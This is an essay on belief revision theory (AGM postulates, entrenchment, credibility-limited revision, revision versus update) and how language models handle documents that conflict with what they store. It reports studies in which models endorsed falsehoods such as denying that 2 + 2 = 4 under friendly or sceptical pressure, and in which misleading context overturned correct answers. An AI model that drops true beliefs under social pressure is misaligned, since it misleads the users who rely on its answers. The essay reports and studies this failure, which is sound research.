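Two supplementary postulates cover conjunctions. Roughly, revising by "p and q" should give the same result as revising by p and then adding q, as long as q is consistent with the beliefs held after the first step.

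The postulates allow surprisingly large changes in belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an operation that satisfies them but discards every old belief whenever p contradicts an old belief. Under this operation, a language model could read that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and from then on believe only that and its consequences. Since the postulates allow this, something else has to determine which beliefs the model keeps.

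### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Suppose a model believes five things: the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, Paris is in France, Rome is in Italy, no building is in both Paris and Rome, and no building is in both France and Italy. It then accepts a document's claim that the tower is in Rome.

The model's old beliefs give two arguments against this claim. One is that the tower is in Paris and no building is in both cities. The other is that the tower is in Paris and therefore in France, while anything in Rome is in Italy, and no building is in both countries. To accept the claim, the model has to give up at least one premise of each argument. It can do this in four ways without giving up more than it needs to.

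| Beliefs the model gives up | What it then believes |
|---|---|
| The tower is in Paris | The tower is in Rome and in Italy; Paris is still in France |
| No building is in both cities; Paris is in France | The tower is in both cities, and Paris is not in France |
| No building is in both cities; Rome is in Italy | The tower is in both cities, and Rome is not in Italy |
| No building is in both cities; no building is in both countries | The tower is in both cities and both countries |

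The number of beliefs the model has to give up depends on how we write them down. The first option looks best because the model gives up one belief, and in the others it gives up two. But if we merged the two rules about buildings into one sentence, "no building is in two places at once", the model could also make room for the claim by giving up that sentence alone.

AGM therefore relies on entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how reluctantly the reasoner should give them up. Suppose the tower's location ranks lowest, the locations of Paris and Rome come next, and the rules about buildings rank highest. Every option except the first gives up a rule about buildings, so the model should stop believing that the tower is in Paris. It should also stop believing that the tower is in France, because that contradicts the new claim, given that Rome is in Italy. It has no reason to change its belief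 about where Paris is.

### Why entrenchment is not probability

Gärdenfors set five conditions on the ranking. It must be transitive, so if A is no more entrenched than B, and B no more than C, then A is no more entrenched than C. A belief is never more entrenched than its consequences, because the model can't stop believing that the tower is in Paris or Lyon while still believing that it is in Paris. A conjunction is at least as entrenched as one of its parts, which together with the previous condition makes it exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part. Sentences that the model doesn't believe come at the bottom. Only logical truths come at the top, so any other belief could in principle be given up.

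Probabilities don't satisfy the condition on conjunctions. In the encyclopedia's example, two claims each have a probability of 0.96, but the probability that both are true is 0.94. If belief required a probability above 0.95, a reasoner would believe each claim but not their conjunction. With a hundred independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, the probability that all are true is only about 0.37. Their conjunction is still as entrenched as the least entrenched of them.

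Entrenchment also depends on how useful a belief is. Gärdenfors thought that a reasoner should generally keep a law of nature over a single fact, because the law explains more. *Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (2024) treats a sentence's entrenchment as the information that would be lost by giving it up, and adds, following Levi, that simplicity and the subject at hand matter too. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, similarly separate a belief's certainty from its centrality, which is how many other beliefs would have to change if it were false. A model could be almost certain of the sodium content of one brand of tablet, even though few of its other beliefs depend on it.

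One weakness of Bayes' rule is that no later evidence can lower a claim's probability once it reaches 1, whereas AGM lets a reasoner give up anything except logic. But AGM needs the ranking as an input, and *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) notes that the theory offers little guidance on how to obtain one. A tester would probably have to infer a language model's ranking from which answers the model abandons first.

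### Allowing a reasoner to say no

Success is the most controversial of the postulates for revision. It would require a model that read the satirical article about rocks to believe that people should eat one a day, and then to revise its beliefs about digestion to fit. AGM covers which other beliefs to change if a document is right, but gives a model no way to conclude that the document is wrong.

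One way around this is to change the input from "the tower is in Rome" to "the document *says* the tower is in Rome". The new input doesn't contradict anything the model believes, so under vacuity the model can simply add it. The model then still needs another rule for deciding whether to believe the document.

Credibility-limited revision adds such a rule. It starts from a set of credible sentences. If the new sentence is in the set, the reasoner revises as usual; otherwise she keeps her beliefs as they were. *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) calls the weakened requirement "relative success". A reasoner who would accept that the tower is in Rome must also be willing to accept the more general claim that it is in Italy, so the set can't be arbitrary. *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) describes Booth and colleagues' version,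 which uses possible states of the world. Some states count as credible, including all those compatible with what the reasoner already believes, and she accepts a claim only if it is true in at least one credible state.

Related proposals use different rules for what to accept. In Makinson's screened revision, the reasoner rejects anything that contradicts certain core beliefs. In selective revision, the reasoner may accept part of a claim. If a website reported that regulators had cut the limit to 3 g after a thousand deaths, a model could accept the new limit but not the death toll.

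In its basic form, credibility-limited revision classes a sentence as credible or not by its content, regardless of who wrote it. For a model reading documents, credibility should also depend on the source, since "the limit is 3 g" might be credible on a regulator's page but not in a forum post. The logic doesn't specify how to decide which claims are credible. A reductionist could require positive reasons to trust the source, and a Bayesian could use the odds formula. Belief revision would then apply once the reader had accepted the claim, which seems to me its natural place among the five views.

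### Recovery and the value of minimal change

AGM has separate postulates for contraction, and the most disputed is recovery. If a reasoner gives up a belief and then adds it back, recovery requires her to regain every belief she lost. This seems right for someone who briefly thinks she has lost the dollar in her pocket, but wrong in another of the encyclopedia's examples. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then stops believing she had any children when a friend tells him the book is a novel. He later learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Under recovery, he must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although his only evidence for this was the novel.

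The reader who breaks recovery is the one who seems rational here, so it doesn't help to reply, as Camargo (2026) does in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, that AGM describes rational revision and people who break its postulates may just be irrational. The problem is smaller when a document replaces one belief with another, because the additional sentences that recovery protects then have the form "either the new claim is true or..." and follow from the new claim anyway.

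Belief bases avoid recovery by listing only the beliefs that a reasoner holds independently. The reasoner derives all its other beliefs from these, and drops a derived belief when it loses its support. One model might store "the tower is in France" separately, while another derives it from the tower being in Paris. If both learn only that the tower isn't in Paris, the first still places it in France, while the second no longer has a belief about which country it is in. Training text states both facts many times, so real models may well be closer to the first.

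Some logicians also doubt that changing as little as possible is a good aim. Suppose a model believes that the tower is brown and in Paris. It accepts one document that puts the tower in Rome, then another that says the tower is green. Under the strictest form of minimal change, the model responds to the first document by moving only the most plausible state with the tower in Rome, a brown tower in Rome, to the top of its plausibility ranking. It still ranks a green tower in Paris above a green tower in Rome, so after the second document it goes back to believing that the tower is in Paris, even though the tower's color gives it no good reason to.

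Lexicographic revision prevents this by ranking every state in which the new claim is true above every state in which it is false. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, reviews results on which methods eventually reach the truth. Kelly showed that strict minimal change can severely limit what a reasoner learns and cause "inductive amnesia". Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets found that lexicographic revision can, under suitable assumptions, learn whatever is learnable, while minimal revision in general can't. Keeping old beliefs is useful only to the extent that they are true, but AGM requires only that they be consistent.

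### Whether models protect their central beliefs

Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, tested whether models keep accepting a general fact when an observation conflicts with it. They wrote 1,709 items based on simple scientific facts. In one, somebody sees a young amphibian living on land, although young amphibians live in water. When GPT-4 had to choose the better explanation, it chose a special circumstance, such as a lack of food in the water, in 79.5% of items, rather than denying the general fact. When it had to choose which of two statements to revise, it kept the general fact in only 15.6% of items. Three of the five people who did the revision task kept it more than half the time.

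The two tasks pose nearly the same choice, so GPT-4 doesn't seem to have applied a stable ranking, though the wording may have contributed to the difference. To protect the fact in the revision task, a model had to pick a negative statement to revise, such as "there is no misidentification or mistake in observation". Some of the general claims were also too strong. If somebody really has observed magnetic cardboard, it is correct to give up the claim that cardboard is never magnetic.

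Sokol and colleagues pressed language models to give up five claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, in 20-turn conversations. The user offered no evidence against the claims, only appeals to friendship and general scepticism about whether a model can know anything. Every model eventually endorsed a falsehood or suspended judgement. The newer models often withstood the appeals to friendship, but gave way after conceding that their confidence was only a product of training. If beliefs are ranked by entrenchment, a reasoner should withdraw that concession long before giving up arithmetic.

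Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way at a turn if it did so in any of five runs, which is a strict test. They also didn't test peripheral claims, so central beliefs might still last longer than peripheral ones.

### Whether the consequences follow

A model that accepts a claim should also accept what follows from it. For example, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, ask where the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy, and expect the answer "Italy". That answer is reasonable, but it assumes that "the tower is in Paris" is more entrenched than "the tower is in France", since the model can't keep both beliefs if it supposes that Paris is in Italy.

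In their main experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were given a premise to assume, then answered yes-or-no questions about causes. Accuracy was at least 90% when the premise repeated something the model knew, and between 60% and 75% when it added something new. When the premise contradicted what the model knew, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. One such premise was that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the question was whether rain then helps cacti to grow. Some of these answers are debatable, and assuming something for the sake of argument isn't the same as believing a document. Still, a model that can't work out what follows from an assumption will probably also struggle to work out what follows from a belief.

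Training on 160 worked examples barely helped GPT-4o with the contradictory premises. In small models that Yamin and colleagues trained from scratch, similar training taught the models to repeat whatever place or thing the premise named, even when the premise was irrelevant. Mixing such examples into the original training instead brought accuracy close to 100%.

Researchers who edit a model's weights see a similar gap. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) gives the example of moving Rome to France, which should also change the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in Rome. According to *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024), editing methods usually change the target fact more than 90% of the time but struggle to get even half of its consequences right. Its explanation is that facts stored in similar parameters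 change together, whether or not they are logically related. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) adds that edits disturb more of the facts that should stay the same when those facts lie close together in the model.

Editing weights differs from reading a document, so these figures don't carry over directly. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) also questions whether language models have beliefs that are editable in the way the theory assumes.

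### Consistent neighbours and misleading context

In *Illusions of Confidence* (January 2026), Xu, Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model holds on to an answer better when it also knows the surrounding facts. They began with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Misleading context cut its accuracy on these questions to 33.8%, so giving the same answer every time was a poor sign of a firm belief.

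They then collected 2,000 facts that don't change over time, each with about eight neighbouring facts. For a question about who held a post in the International Mathematical Union, the neighbours might concern that person's career. A fact's score is the share of correct answers to the main question, multiplied by the geometric mean of the same share for each neighbour. Xu and colleagues took the questions that a model always answered correctly and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. The misleading context was either a conversation among other AI agents or a text attributed to a source such as a blog or an academic paper. Some of it stated the wrong answer, and some gave only true facts about a plausible wrong answer.

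| Model | Accuracy after misleading agents: low score / high score | Accuracy after misleading sources: low score / high score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% / 84.0% | 79.2% / 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.8% / 82.4% | 75.2% / 85.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 77.3% / 88.1% | 77.8% / 87.1% |
| OLMo2-32B | 71.4% / 81.3% | 80.3% / 88.2% |

Answers with consistent neighbours did better in every comparison, by about 8 to 12 percentage points. This fits the idea that well-connected beliefs are more entrenched, but the design doesn't show that the neighbours cause the resistance, since a subject's frequent appearance in the training text could produce both. The resistance also fits credibility-limited revision better than standard AGM, in which even a deeply entrenched belief gives way to any document that contradicts it.

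Xu and colleagues also taught Qwen2.5 100 facts it hadn't known, training it to give the same answers whatever text came before the question. When the context was misleading, its accuracy averaged 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. But every context in these tests pointed to a wrong answer, so a model that ignored all documents would have scored perfectly. They acknowledge that the same training could protect false beliefs from correction.

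## Whether the document and the stored belief really disagree

All five views cover what to do when a document contradicts something the reader believes, but sometimes the contradiction is only apparent. If a leaflet's figure of 3 g applies to one product and a model's stored figure of 4 g applies to the drug in general, the model can keep both. A model therefore has to work out whether two figures refer to the same thing before choosing between them.

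### Conflicts that are only apparent

A document and a stored belief may seem to disagree because two people or places share a name. A model that has stored 1963 as Michael Jordan's birth year may read a page that gives 1956, which is correct for a professor of the same name. A model could also miss a real conflict between an American drug label and a British one if it didn't know that acetaminophen is paracetamol.

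A description may fit something other than what the author had in mind, or nothing at all. In an example from the philosopher Keith Donnellan, someone at a party asks who the man drinking a martini is, but the man she is looking at has water in his glass. Her question is still about him. Suppose a website reports that the FDA's new rule sets the paracetamol limit at 3 g, but there is no new rule. The author may have meant the working group's 2009 recommendation, in which case the report is roughly right about that recommendation. If the author had nothing real in mind, Bertrand Russell would have called the statement false, and P. F. Strawson would have called it neither true nor false. On either view, no new rule contradicts the model's belief that the limit is 4 g.

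A document and a stored belief can seem to conflict only because they refer to tablets of different strengths. "Six tablets a day" comes to 3 g if each tablet contains 500 mg, but to 3.9 g if each contains 650 mg. They may also concern different patients, as when a leaflet is for adults who weigh less than 50 kg. Two pages with different dates may each have been right when they were written. And "April 1912" doesn't contradict "10 April 1912" as the date the Titanic sailed, because the second is just more precise.

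Finally, a text can contain a claim that its author doesn't assert. An article may quote "no more than 3 g a day" as an example of a misprint. A pharmacy teacher may ask students how many tablets a patient could take if the limit were 3 g. A nurse in a novel may tell a patient that the limit is 3 g. The satirical article about rocks was a joke. None of these authors is reporting a dose limit or a dietary fact, so there is no testimony to weigh.

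### Charity and its limits

According to the principle of charity, an interpreter should, other things being equal, prefer a reading on which the speaker is right or at least reasonable. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson made the principle central to the theory of interpretation, and Coady's argument about the Martians relies on something like it. A model reading a leaflet has a more ordinary reason to be charitable, because people who write about dose limits probably leave out which product or patients they mean more often than they get the number wrong.

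The danger is that a model can nearly always find a charitable reading. A model that had wrongly stored 8 g could suppose that every leaflet giving 4 g was for small adults. It would then conclude that neither it nor the leaflets were wrong, and it would never correct its figure.

The odds formula helps to distinguish a reasonable reading from an excuse. Take the earlier leaflet, from a source that is right 80% of the time and scatters its errors over ten values, and a model with a prior of 5% for 3 g. Let *s* be the probability, before the model sees the figure, that the leaflet gives the general adult limit. Let *r* be the probability that a leaflet about something else would give 3 g, and assume that this other limit reveals nothing about the general one. The likelihood ratio is then

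[0.80*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)] / [0.02*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)]

If *s* is 1, the ratio is 40 and the model should be 68% confident in 3 g, as before. If *s* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.5, the ratio is 0.74 / 0.116, or about 6.4, and the model should be only 25% confident.

| Probability that the leaflet gives the general limit | Credence in 3 g, if half of other leaflets give 3 g | Credence in 3 g, if 2% of other leaflets give 3 g |
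|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68% | 68% |
| 95% | 48% | 67% |
| 80% | 25% | 63% |
| 50% | 12% | 52% |

Even a 5% chance that the leaflet is about a different subject makes a large difference in the middle column, because the 3 g figure is evidence about the subject. Given what the model believes, about 6% of leaflets on the general limit would say 3 g, compared with half of other leaflets. After reading "3 g", the model should lower its probability that the leaflet gives the general limit from 80% to 32%.

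The right-hand column limits how charitably a model can interpret the document. The model has little reason to suppose that the document is about something else unless 3 g is a common figure for some particular alternative. The text of the page matters too. The FDA's page states that its limit is for adults and children of 12 and over, which leaves *s* close to 1, so the model whose stored figure is 8 g could not reasonably dismiss the page as advice for small adults.

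### Types of conflict in search results

In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues asked trained annotators to read the Google results for 458 queries, about nine results per query, and classify how the results disagreed. Each type of disagreement calls for a different answer.

| Relation between the results | Queries | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answers plainly |
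| Complementary information | 115 | Combines the answers without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Summarises the sides neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Prefers the recent figure |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignores the false source |

Results count as complementary if one person could reasonably agree with all of them. Google's short extracts for "When did Toyota first come?" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history.

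Of the 297 queries whose results differed, 115 (39%) were complementary, and only five involved misinformation. Cattan and colleagues took their queries from collections known to produce conflicts, so these shares don't describe ordinary searches. They also compared documents with one another, not with a model's stored knowledge. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that knowledge conflicts are rare in text retrieved for real claims, and that artificial test sets exaggerate their effect.

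Models are only moderately good at recognising the type. The best model Cattan and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right on 65.3% of queries. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the test in October 2026 on 406 of the queries. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.3% this time, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0%.

Knowing the type helps a model write a suitable answer. In the 2025 experiments, supplying the correct type raised the share of suitable answers by an average of 24 percentage points. The gain was smaller in the retest, from 87.9% to 95.3%, partly because the automatic judge was more lenient.

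Khatri and colleagues also took 96 queries whose results didn't conflict and rewrote one result for each to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed the conflict in 28% of the altered sets and wrongly reported some kind of conflict in 25% of the unaltered ones.

Khatri and colleagues also found what looks like excessive charity in Jev 1.13, a decision model that gives probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text. In a small pilot sample, they asked it whether all the results for a query could be correct. Its average probability of "yes" was 0.81 for complementary results and 0.69 for contested topics. A procedure that relied on this question early on classified 89 of 102 contested topics as complementary. Asking only whether two texts *could* both be right is therefore a poor test of whether they disagree. A model also needs to estimate how likely they are to be about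 different things.

### Telling namesakes apart

Shared names make good experiments because documents that give different answers can all be true. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, used Wikipedia's disambiguation pages to write 36,098 questions, each with documents about different people or places that share a name. Asked when Senator Grundy served, Llama 2 7B merged two senators into one, replying that he served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. GPT-4 matched every answer to the right person or place on about 38% of questions, and on 58% after seeing two worked examples.

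In *Who's Who*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) asked language models 5,152 questions about namesakes, such as the three George Washingtons (a president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist). GPT-3.5 answered 97.9% correctly when it saw one document at a time, so it could find the facts easily, but it answered only 36.0% correctly when it saw the documents together. A warning about the conflict, with examples, raised this to 58.9%. Llama 3 70B reached 83.8% without a warning, so the weakness already varied a lot between models in 2024.

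Real searches can return namesakes and errors together. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built 500 such questions for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*. One set of documents gives the birth years of both Michael Jordans and includes a page that falsely gives 1998 for the basketball player. To answer with 1963 and 1956 but not 1998, the model has to recognize that two of the pages describe different men and that the third is wrong. Llama 3.3 70B gave all the right answers and no wrong ones on 32.6% of these questions, compared with 54.2% on questions from AmbigDocs, which have no planted errors. Without any documents it scored 5.8%, since models that rely on stored knowledge tend to mention only one of the namesakes.

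The order of the documents also matters. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, measured how evenly models drew on the documents about each namesake, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 100 (using only one). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20.5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 24.3, GPT-5 26.1 and Llama 3.1 8B 41.5. For the Llama model, the first of about three documents per question accounted for 69% of the total contribution.

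A model can be much better at telling apart people who share a name when it has a good description of each. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, asked five models whether two names in records of the Mongol world belonged to the same person. In five pairs, the names were identical but belonged to different people, such as two people called Oghul Qaimish. With only the names to go on, the models got all 25 answers wrong. After reading descriptions drawn from the historical sources, they got 24 right and declined to answer once. But Qwen3-8B correctly separated ten pairs when it saw only descriptions, then wrongly merged them when it saw the names as well.

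Background information can also mislead. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), two Claude models judged 372 pairs of similar author names in transport research. They agreed on 157 pairs, and on 96 of those both answered "unsure". Both models were confident that Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim were one person, apparently because the names shared coauthors, even though the given names are different.

For the paracetamol leaflet, these results suggest that the model should compare the product, strength and patients before comparing the doses, because two limits that both mention paracetamol may not be the same limit.

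### Claims that nobody made

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, tested whether models notice when a text doesn't assert something. They took 50 simple questions and replaced the real subjects with invented ones, so that stored knowledge could not help. If a text states that Zorg is a stew, a model should answer "a stew" when asked what Zorg is. If it states only that Zorg *could have been* a stew, or what would follow if Zorg *were* one, the model should reply that the text doesn't answer the question.

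GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral were nearly perfect on plain statements, and all but Mixtral handled "not" fairly well. All four did far worse with "might have" and "if". Basmov and colleagues found that about 95% of GPT-3.5's errors on texts that gave no answer came from ignoring the qualifying words and treating the claim as a fact.

They then repeated the test with real subjects. Models made more of these mistakes when the unasserted claim matched their stored knowledge. One passage said that if Ryan Reynolds had made different romantic choices, he would have been married to Scarlett Johansson in 2012. Asked whom he was married to that year, a model answered "Scarlett Johansson". When the claim contradicted stored knowledge, most models correctly declined to answer more often. But they also declined more often when a plain statement contradicted their stored knowledge, so they were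 probably reacting to the conflict rather than to the word "if".

These models all date from 2023, and newer ones may well do better. The experiment still shows why anyone testing whether a model *believes* documents should first check that it can tell which claims a document makes. A model that ignores "if" may appear to trust a text it has misread.

### When the ambiguity remains

If a leaflet doesn't say which product or type of patient its 3 g limit applies to, and nothing else makes this clear, the model should keep 4 g as its best estimate of the general limit, but with somewhat less confidence. It should also remember 3 g as a limit for an unknown product or group.

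If a user can supply the missing fact, the model should ask for it. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) studies questions that leave out such a fact, such as when "the park" opens if the documents cover several parks. For paracetamol, the model could ask which tablets the user has and whether she weighs less than 50 kg. But asking can make more work for the user. Pham and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often responded to their hardest questions by pointing out that several people shared the name and asking which one the user meant. They considered this safe but not directly helpful, since the user then had to read all the documents to find out.

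If the model can't ask, it can give both answers and state what each applies to: 4 g in general, and 3 g according to a leaflet that doesn't specify which patients it covers. Lee and colleagues point out that when a name could refer to several people but one is much more likely, answering about that person may be more useful than not answering. This is reasonable for a name like George Washington but riskier for a drug dose.

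A model that merges records may have to withhold a verdict. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), an AI agent that checked matched names withheld a verdict mostly when several people or places shared a name. When it did give a verdict, its few disagreements with the reference answers also mostly involved shared names, such as two villages with the same name, where it should have withheld a verdict too.

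A patient who asks how much she can safely take today needs a usable answer even if the model can't tell which limit applies to her. An adult who takes no more than 3 g is within both limits, so the model can recommend staying below 3 g until she checks with a pharmacist.

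## Whether the belief was mistaken or the world has changed

Suppose a language model's stored belief is that Smith is a company's chief executive, but a document names Jones. Smith may never have held the post, or she may have left it since the training text was written. If the model trusts the document, it should answer "Jones" either way, but the two explanations have different consequences for its other beliefs.

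Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished revising beliefs from updating them in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). A reasoner revises her beliefs when she gets new information about a world that has stayed the same, and updates them when the world has changed. Most changes to a database, such as raising Joe's salary by 5%, are updates. Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that the AGM postulates, which describe revision, must be changed drastically to describe updating.

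### A book and a magazine

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person knows that a table has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If she then learns that there is a book on the table, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If she learns instead that somebody has since put a book there, she shouldn't, because the magazine may have been there already. In both cases she ends up believing that there is a book on the table, but her other beliefs differ.

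Logicians model this with possible worlds, which here are complete descriptions of what is on the table. Her original beliefs allow two worlds, one with only a book and one with only a magazine. In revision, she looks for the worlds containing a book that are closest to her beliefs as a whole. "Only a book" is already one of her possibilities, so she keeps it and drops the other. In update, she finds the closest world containing a book for each possibility separately. If there was only a book, that world stays the same. If there was only a magazine, the closest world has a book and a magazine. She can't tell which of these two resulting worlds she is in, so she keeps both as possibilities.

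Joe's salary works the same way. Someone who thinks that Joe earns either $40,000 or $50,000 should conclude after the 5% raise that he earns either $42,000 or $52,500. The news changes both figures but gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Each method has a counterpart for probabilities. Conditioning, the usual Bayesian method, removes the possibilities that the new information rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Imaging, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1976, moves each possibility's probability to the closest possibility in which the new sentence is true. Suppose the reasoner was 70% confident that the magazine was on the table.

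| What is on the table | Before | After learning that it holds a book (conditioning) | After learning that somebody added a book (imaging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a book | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Only a magazine | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 70% |

Revision and update both assume that a report conveys only its content, which Friedman and Halpern call a strong assumption in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*. A trekker in Nepal who learns that it is raining in Boston has probably also learned that Nepal has cable television. Likewise, the headline "Jones succeeds Smith" confirms that Smith had the job, so news of a change can make the old belief about the past more credible.

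### What the model should conclude about its sources

Suppose a model believes that Smith runs a company, and a document says that Jones does. If Jones replaced Smith last March, the model's belief is still true of the earlier period. The model should keep it, with the date attached, because a user may ask who ran the company in 2023. The pages that named Smith were right, so the model has no new reason to doubt what else they reported. If Smith never held the post, the model should drop the belief entirely and trust those pages less about the other directors.

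A change can still make other old beliefs doubtful. New chief executives sometimes replace the finance director, so the model should be less sure that the finance director it knows of still has the job, though it has no reason to doubt that she once had it.

The distinction matters less if beliefs include dates. Friedman and Halpern argue that revision requires only that the truth of each sentence stay fixed, even if the world changes. If Smith leaves the job, "Smith is chief executive" becomes false, but the truth of "Smith was chief executive on 1 June 2024" doesn't change. They show that once every sentence has a date, update becomes very close to AGM revision.

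Without dates, a model that always assumed the world had changed would also make mistakes. Friedman and Halpern discuss an example in which a woman parks her car with a full tank, goes indoors, and later finds the car where she left it, but then notices that the tank is no longer full. Her husband has a key, so he may have driven the car while she was inside. On Friedman and Halpern's interpretation, Katsuno and Mendelzon's update rules this out, because it puts any abnormal event as late as possible. Under update, the fuel must have disappeared after she came back out. Similarly, a model that only used update would infer that Jones took over after the latest page it had learned from was written, even if that page was already wrong at the time.

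### The chance that a belief is out of date

If chief executives serve seven years on average and leave at a constant rate, the probability that one has left after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/7). A two-year-old belief about who holds the job therefore has about a 25% chance of being out of date, and a five-year-old belief has about a 51% chance. (A constant rate means that someone in her tenth year is no more likely to leave than someone in her first, which is probably only roughly true.) Even without a document, the model should be at most 75% confident in its two-year-old belief.

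The age of a belief also affects how readily the model should accept news that contradicts it. Suppose a website reports that Smith has left her post, and the report has a likelihood ratio of 30, like the earlier story about the FDA. If the model's information that Smith holds the post is two years old, it should be 91% confident after reading the report that she has left. If the information is two months old, the prior chance that she has left is only about 2.4%, and the model should be 42% confident after reading the same report.

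A model often doesn't know how old its belief is. Its training cutoff, the date its training text ends, is only the latest possible date for what it learned in training. The text about Smith may be years older. The web may also have many more pages about a chief executive who served for fifteen years than about a successor who started a month before the cutoff, so the model's belief could already have been out of date when training ended.

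The model also needs today's date, which developers can supply in the prompt. If they don't, a model that assumes it is still the day of its cutoff will treat all its beliefs as more up to date than they are. It would do better to average over the amounts of time that may have passed. If it treats every interval from zero to four years since Smith was certainly in the post as equally likely, it should put the chance that she has left at about 24%.

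The document's date matters too. A page from 2019 may name Jones because she was Smith's predecessor. A recent date doesn't guarantee recent information either, since it may only show when somebody last edited the page's layout.

### How models treat changing facts

A model should generally accept a document's correction more readily when it concerns a fact that often changes. In an early test, models did the reverse. DynamicQA, a 2024 dataset, has questions about facts that never change, facts that change over time, and facts that depend on point of view. Augenstein, who helped to create it, reports that altered passages shifted models' answers more on unchanging facts than on changing ones. The changeability of a fact predicted resistance more consistently than how well known it was. One possible reason is that training text contains several answers to a question whose answer changes. If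 a model already divides its probability among them, a passage that supports one may shift its output less.

That test is now outdated, and newer work often studies assistants that remember what a user told them. These experiments test whether models detect that something has changed, but they don't directly measure trust in stored knowledge, because the old and new information are both in the supplied context.

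Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In one, a user says she cycles to work, and months later mentions that she has broken her leg. The researchers then asked three kinds of question. For this scenario, they asked directly whether the user still cycles to work, requested a maintenance plan for the bike on the assumption that she does, and requested a commuting plan without mentioning cycling or the leg.

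In half the scenarios, both remarks are about the same subject, as when a user says they live in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities in Portland. In the other half, the change has an indirect consequence, as in the broken leg example. The table gives the share of good answers for each half, with the same-subject scenarios first.

| System | Direct question | Request that assumes the old situation | Request that depends on the new situation |
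|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% |
| CUPMem, with GPT-4o mini | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest overall among existing systems, at 55.2%. It usually identified the old information as out of date when asked, but accepted it when the user assumed it was still true. Models released since these tests in May 2026 may do better.

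LightMem, a memory system that Chao and colleagues examined closely, retrieved the new remark for 77.5% of the direct questions, but it still failed more than half of those questions, so finding the new information wasn't the main difficulty. When it stored the new remarks, it often recalled the old ones too, but marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing a change. When new information arrives, CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, immediately decides which memories are out of date. This raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, though it still did worse than Gemini at making plans.

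Some of the scenarios are less clear-cut than the scoring implies. In one, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion that dry heat has driven indoors and into a boot. This is supposed to show that the user has moved, but the user could be on holiday. In another, a broken leg makes a belief about cycling false, but legs heal, so the belief may become true again. An ideal reasoner would sometimes just lower its confidence in the old belief, or ask the user.

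Dates can help a model spot a change, but they can also mislead it. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave four small Qwen3 models a calendar entry that placed a meeting in Room B and an old note that placed it in Room A. The smallest model followed the note 19% of the time, and the other three almost never did. The researchers then made the note look more current. In the most convincing version, the smallest model followed it 63% of the time and the largest 100%. In a separate test of dates, making the note just one day newer than the calendar entry was enough to produce the effect.

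Hu and Ramachandran count these answers as errors because the calendar is authoritative. But a newer note might well mean somebody has moved the meeting, and the larger models could read the dates correctly, so they may have been applying a sensible rule to a false date. Labelling the note as a note removed the effect, and working out beforehand which room was current brought all four models close to perfect accuracy.

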